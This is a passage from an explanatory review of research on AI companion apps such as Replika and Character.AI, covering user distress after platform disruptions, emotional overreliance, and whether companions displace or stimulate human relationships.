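Similar events have since affected many other companions. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 in *Disrupted Companionship*, including the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. For the 19 events with enough Reddit data, they used software to label the language of posts and comments, then compared the 90 days before each event with the two weeks after. After an average disruption, the odds of anxious language rose immediately by about 10%, of stressed language by 6% and of suicidal language by 11.5%, although the margin of uncertainty on the last figure includes no change. The odds of stressed language then fell slightly from day to day.

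Disruptions had worse effects when they took away something the relationship depended on. If a milder disruption left the odds of suicidal language unchanged, the estimated rise for one of these would be about 46%. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations or keep using the previous version. Do and colleagues rated Replika's 2023 update as high-risk on both counts, and also for the lack of warning. Their list probably favours the worst cases, since it included changes that left the companion accessible only if they had provoked a documented backlash. They measured the language of whole forums, not the health of the people in them.

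### Reliance without visible harm

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, try to avoid the circular definition by coding how a person relies on a chatbot separately from whether harm results. They read conversations instead of posts about them, using Replika or Character.AI chat histories donated by participants in Hwang and colleagues' survey. After excluding pure storytelling, they had 114 conversations from 110 adults. They found behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 72 conversations (63.2%) and observable harm in 12 (10.5%).

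The larger figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a conversation counted if it contained even one of 14 behaviours. The most common was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which appeared in 58 conversations and which the researchers say isn't necessarily a problem. Users sought comfort or emotional support in 16 conversations, and the researchers coded a compulsive return to the chatbot in only one. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages they linked to overreliance.

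The 10.5% may be too low, because the researchers could count only harm visible in the chat. Among participants whose files had usable dates, the median history also covered about a tenth of a day, which leaves little time for dependence to develop. The researchers also did not fully separate reliance from harm, since they listed "dependency" as a harm and it accounts for 19 of the 117 instances they recorded.

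One of the 12 cases closely resembles that of the Reddit user who imagined Replika waiting by the phone. This person treated a chatbot as a romantic partner and, in the researchers' paraphrase, told it they felt really guilty for not making enough time for it. They also said it had saved their life. The chats in the collection date from 2023 to 2025, so role-taking was not confined to Replika in 2021. It is unknown how common role-taking is among Replika users, partly because 70% of the wider dataset came from Character.AI. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that overreliance causes harm, and they recommend following users over time to find out which patterns precede harm and which stay harmless.

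## Do these relationships replace human ties?

An hour a day with Replika reduces a user's human contact if they would otherwise have spent that time seeing or calling someone, an effect called displacement. If no one was offering company, the use is compensation. If using Replika leads someone to see more people, or to get on better with the people they already see, the effect is stimulation.

The displacement and stimulation hypotheses come from older arguments about the internet. Maples and colleagues describe displacement as the claim that chatbots will crowd out human relationships and so make people lonelier. The stimulation hypothesis is that such technology reduces loneliness and helps people form new bonds. Both hypotheses link human contact to loneliness, but a user might see friends less and still feel less lonely because Replika provides company instead. A study that measures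 only loneliness can therefore miss displacement.

Ruth, an invented user, has moved to a town where she knows nobody, and she talks to Replika from dinner until bedtime. Without it, she would have watched television, so the app compensates for missing human contact and takes none away, however many hours she spends on it. In the spring, a colleague might invite her out. Replika would displace human contact if she stayed at home to use it when she would otherwise have gone, but would stimulate human contact if practising conversation with it gave her the nerve to accept.

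Daniel lives with his partner and used to tell her what was worrying him. Now he tells Replika, for ten minutes before bed. The couple spend as many hours together as before, so a survey of time spent together would find no change, and Daniel may not feel lonely. This is still displacement if he would otherwise have kept confiding in her, but it is compensation if he had already stopped, perhaps after a bad quarrel. This matters for his partner too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living with AI Companions* that when someone turns from people to a chatbot, those people also lose chances for support and shared experience.

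Nobody can observe what Ruth or Daniel would have done without the app. Users can guess, and an experiment can estimate the app's average effect on a group, but neither can show for certain what a particular person would have done.

### What the early studies reported

The three early studies contain examples of compensation and stimulation, and a few hints of displacement. One reviewer in Ta's collection recommended Replika for times when friends are busy, which is compensation, at least temporarily. Other reviewers described something closer to stimulation. One was "slowly learning to open up to people now", and another was using the app to improve "horrible" social skills. In the survey, a 42-year-old woman said that Replika had encouraged her to find ways to engage with other people. A 57-year-old woman said that people who knew nothing about her Replika could see the change in her. These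 are self-reports that no friend or relative confirmed, and someone can feel more skilled without seeing people more often.

Skjuve's interviewees felt that their relationship with Replika was good for them, but they gave a more mixed account of how it affected their wider social lives. Some sensed a stigma. This could harm human ties even if Replika takes no time away from them, because a user who expects ridicule may hide the relationship. A 32-year-old man whom Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Digital Companionship* wasn't comfortable telling family and friends about his Replika, since "They would think I am crazy."

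Laestadius and colleagues found that lonely users posting on Reddit generally said they had come to Replika because they were already lonely, not that Replika had made them lonely. This is consistent with users first turning to Replika to compensate for a lack of human company, but it is weaker evidence about what happened next, since someone who arrives lonely can still turn down company later. For some users Replika was a first relationship, while others had turned to it out of disappointment with a past or current partner. Those with a current partner were in a similar position to Daniel, and a single post can't show whether they would otherwise have repaired the relationship. Some users credited Replika with improving their social skills. Others worried about what would happen to their relationship with Replika if they found a human partner, which suggests that they expected the two to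 compete.

In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, Ta-Johnson, Boatfield and colleagues (2022) looked at why people had first tried Replika. Their 66 respondents were apparently the same people as in Ta's survey, since the reported demographics match exactly, so the paper doesn't add an independent sample. Of the 59 answers they analysed, 27 (46%) mentioned general interest, 19 (32%) an interest in artificial intelligence, 14 (24%) loneliness and 4 (7%) a wish for companionship. One answer could count under several motives. A few respondents clearly described using Replika to make up for a lack of human company, such as a 22-year-old man who had been alone in a hospital.

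Many of these users came out of curiosity, and a smaller group came because they lacked company. But a person's reason for downloading an app does not reliably predict how they will use it a year later. Among the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues followed, those who used chatbots more heavily at the start later used them more for companionship, even after the team accounted for whether they had originally come for it.

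### The argument for displacement

The argument for displacement starts from the benefits that users report. Replika meets a need for company, which is one reason people seek each other out, so users have less reason to make that effort. Time spent with Replika also leaves less time for other people. According to this argument, both effects reduce human contact.

Replika can reduce human contact either by taking up a user's time or by weakening their motive to see people. The time it takes can limit contact even for a user who wants to see people as much as ever. If it weakens that motive, ten minutes of use a day can be enough to reduce contact, as may have happened with Daniel. Both arguments assume that the user had human contact available to lose, so neither applies to Ruth until her colleague invites her out.

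Users' accounts provide plenty of support for the claim that Replika meets a need for company. Manoli's team interviewed 15 heavy users of Replika for *She's Like a Person but Better*, first published in 2025. All reported benefits to their mental health, and many said the app had relieved their loneliness immediately. The claim is also more likely to hold for this newer version of Replika than for the version that Ta and Skjuve studied.

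Yet everyone in those interviews also named things a chatbot couldn't give them, above all physical presence. A 52-year-old man who called himself married to his Replika took it for walks in the park on his phone, but said this wasn't the same as going with a human being and holding hands. If Replika meets only part of their need for companionship, users still have some reason to see people.

Maples and colleagues surveyed students who had used Replika for more than a month and found that 90% were lonely on a standard scale, 43% severely or very severely. The researchers had not measured the students' loneliness before they started using Replika, so the app may have reduced it, but it had clearly not ended it for most of them. However, 90% also perceived medium to high social support, so most seem to have had people to turn to, and human contact that they could lose.

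### A three-week experiment

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They analysed the 155 who finished and found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, a scale that covers friendships, family ties and a sense of belonging. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how they rated the effect of their assigned activity on their relationships. These results count against a large average effect, good or bad, from three weeks of light use. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small one.

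The Replika group did have a stronger desire to connect than the word-game group, averaging 1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7, and 1.94 against 1.49 on day 14. The difference was no longer significant on day 21. This pattern fits poorly with the argument that a chatbot weakens the motive to seek out other people, which predicts that the Replika group would want company less.

Guingrich and Graziano interpret the result as a greater desire to connect with other people, but their questions don't quite measure that. In the three items, participants reported whether they wanted or needed someone to talk to, support, or company "right now". None of the items specified a human, so a participant looking forward to the next chat with Replika could have scored high. The items also don't measure whether participants who wanted company arranged to see anyone.

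Another of their results makes users' reports of stimulation harder to rely on. The more humanlike participants found Replika, the more they said it had helped their social interactions and relationships, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21. But finding it humanlike had no significant relationship with their scores for social health. The social health scale is broad and may not register small improvements within three weeks. Alternatively, people who warm to a chatbot may overestimate how much it has helped them with other people. In that case, the accounts of better social skills in app reviews and on Reddit are weaker evidence too.

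People assigned to Replika may differ from people who choose it. Ten minutes a day takes up very little of a person's social time, whereas Manoli's team accepted only people who used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifying, which restricted the personal disclosure that many users value. They also paid $110 for completing the study, plus bonuses for regular use, so participants had a reason to continue even if they were bored.

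Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 people from the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had continued to use the app after the study, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) in the word-games group. Only six of the 14 said they were still using Replika. The argument that Replika displaces human ties is mainly about people like those six, and we can learn little about them from an average across the whole group.

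Replika could be either more or less likely to displace human contact among people who choose to use it. They may have few people to see, and so little contact to lose. They may also find people tiring and Replika easy, which makes it more tempting to stay at home. The researchers compared the 31 Replika participants who were more vulnerable, judged by mental health, loneliness, self-esteem and similar measures, with the other 47, and found no significant difference in how strongly they felt the chatbot had affected their relationships. But the researchers paid participants to chat, so this result may not apply to vulnerable people who download the app themselves, for example after a divorce.

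An experiment with ChatGPT came closer to the pattern that the displacement argument predicts. Guingrich and Graziano summarize the study, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in which 981 people talked to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less with other people, as one would expect if the chatbot was meeting part of their need for company. However, the differences were very small and every participant used ChatGPT, so the changes may reflect whatever else was happening in people's lives that month. Participants who spent more time with it tended to be lonelier and to socialize less, but they partly chose how much time to spend.

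### Time with chatbots and time with people

Zhang and colleagues studied people who had chosen their chatbots and used them for much longer, though on Character.AI rather than Replika. They surveyed 1,182 American users and reached 439 of them again after an average of about 12 months. Their measure of engagement combined time spent with chatbots each day, the number of chatbots a person felt able to confide in, and answers to questions such as whether the person would be sorry to lose them.

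At follow-up, people who engaged more heavily with chatbots spent somewhat less time with others in person (β = −0.17). Someone one standard deviation above average in engagement would be about a sixth of a standard deviation below average in face-to-face time, if the other factors in the model were equal. The team found similarly modest links for using chatbots as companions (−0.14) and for telling them personal things (−0.15).

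This is consistent with displacement, as Zhang and colleagues say, but equally consistent with compensation. They asked about in-person contact only at follow-up, in the same survey that measured current engagement, so they can't tell whether heavy users had lost contact over the year or had never had much. Ruth, who talks to a chatbot all evening because she sees nobody, would fit the pattern well.

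A third factor could also produce the link. The question about in-person contact covers time with classmates and coworkers as well as friends and family, so someone who lost a job during the year would report less contact. They might then fill the time with a chatbot, even though it hadn't displaced anyone. The question also leaves out phone calls and wouldn't capture a case like Daniel's, in which time spent with people stays the same but the confiding stops.

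The paper also links heavy engagement to lower well-being through a lack of human contact. Part of that link comes from how well-being was measured, because three of the six questions are about loneliness, belonging and support from other people.

The people who returned may not represent those who began. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, and the team could adjust statistically only for characteristics it had measured. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. The researchers counted their engagement as zero, and leaving them out didn't change the findings. It would be useful to know why those 108 stopped, since quitting after making friends means something very different from quitting out of boredom.

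To tell whether chatbots displace human contact or compensate for a lack of it, researchers would have to measure both chatbot use and human contact at least twice. They could then see whether heavy use comes before a fall in contact or low contact comes before a rise in use. Both could happen to the same person, who might turn to a chatbot out of loneliness, then accept fewer invitations and end up lonelier.

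Folk and Dunn (2026) ask a related question in *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* Zhang and colleagues cite it among several works that associate AI companions with greater loneliness, problematic reliance or less social activity offline. However, the paper asks about loneliness, and a user can become lonelier without seeing other people less often. Even strong evidence that using AI for companionship precedes loneliness would not show whether users became lonelier because it replaced human contact.

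### What users say about their own relationships

Users can compare their lives before and after Replika, at least roughly, so it makes sense to ask them whether the app changed their human relationships. When Maples and colleagues asked students this, more said Replika had stimulated those relationships than said it had displaced them. The team reported separately on the 30 students who credited Replika with stopping them from attempting suicide. Among the other 976, 23% reported stimulation and 8% displacement. The paper lists the remaining 69% as "did not report", which may include both students who had noticed no change and students who skipped the question, which was optional. Among the 30, 37% reported stimulation and 13% displacement, and 50% did not report.

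In both groups, reports of stimulation outnumbered reports of displacement by about three to one. This is good evidence that many users believe Replika helped them with other people, but weaker evidence of how often each effect occurred, because stimulation is probably easier to notice. A student who rehearses an apology with Replika and then makes up with a friend will remember it, but one who gradually stops phoning home may not notice the change or connect it with the app.

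Manoli and colleagues interviewed a 40-year-old woman with a visible disability who had been going out as little as possible. She and her Replika wrote a plan for leaving the house, which included texting it if she needed help. If she now sees more people as a result, Replika has stimulated human contact, and it is hard to see whom it would have displaced.

Nearly all the Replika users said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, though many rejected the idea that they had to choose. A 41-year-old woman who had become isolated after a divorce called Replika "more like a complement than a competition". But she was speaking of a future partner, and said in the same answer that she didn't know what she would do if that partner made her choose. People in her position are partly predicting that Replika would complement a human relationship, and they can't test this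 until they have both.

One interviewee came much closer to displacement. A 43-year-old man said he had stopped looking for human dates as soon as he met his Replika, Alice, because she gave him all he needed without the "hassle" of a human partner. As the argument predicts, having his needs met had weakened his motive to seek people. But he also believed romance was no longer realistic for him after a divorce and with a child to raise, so he might have given up dating anyway.
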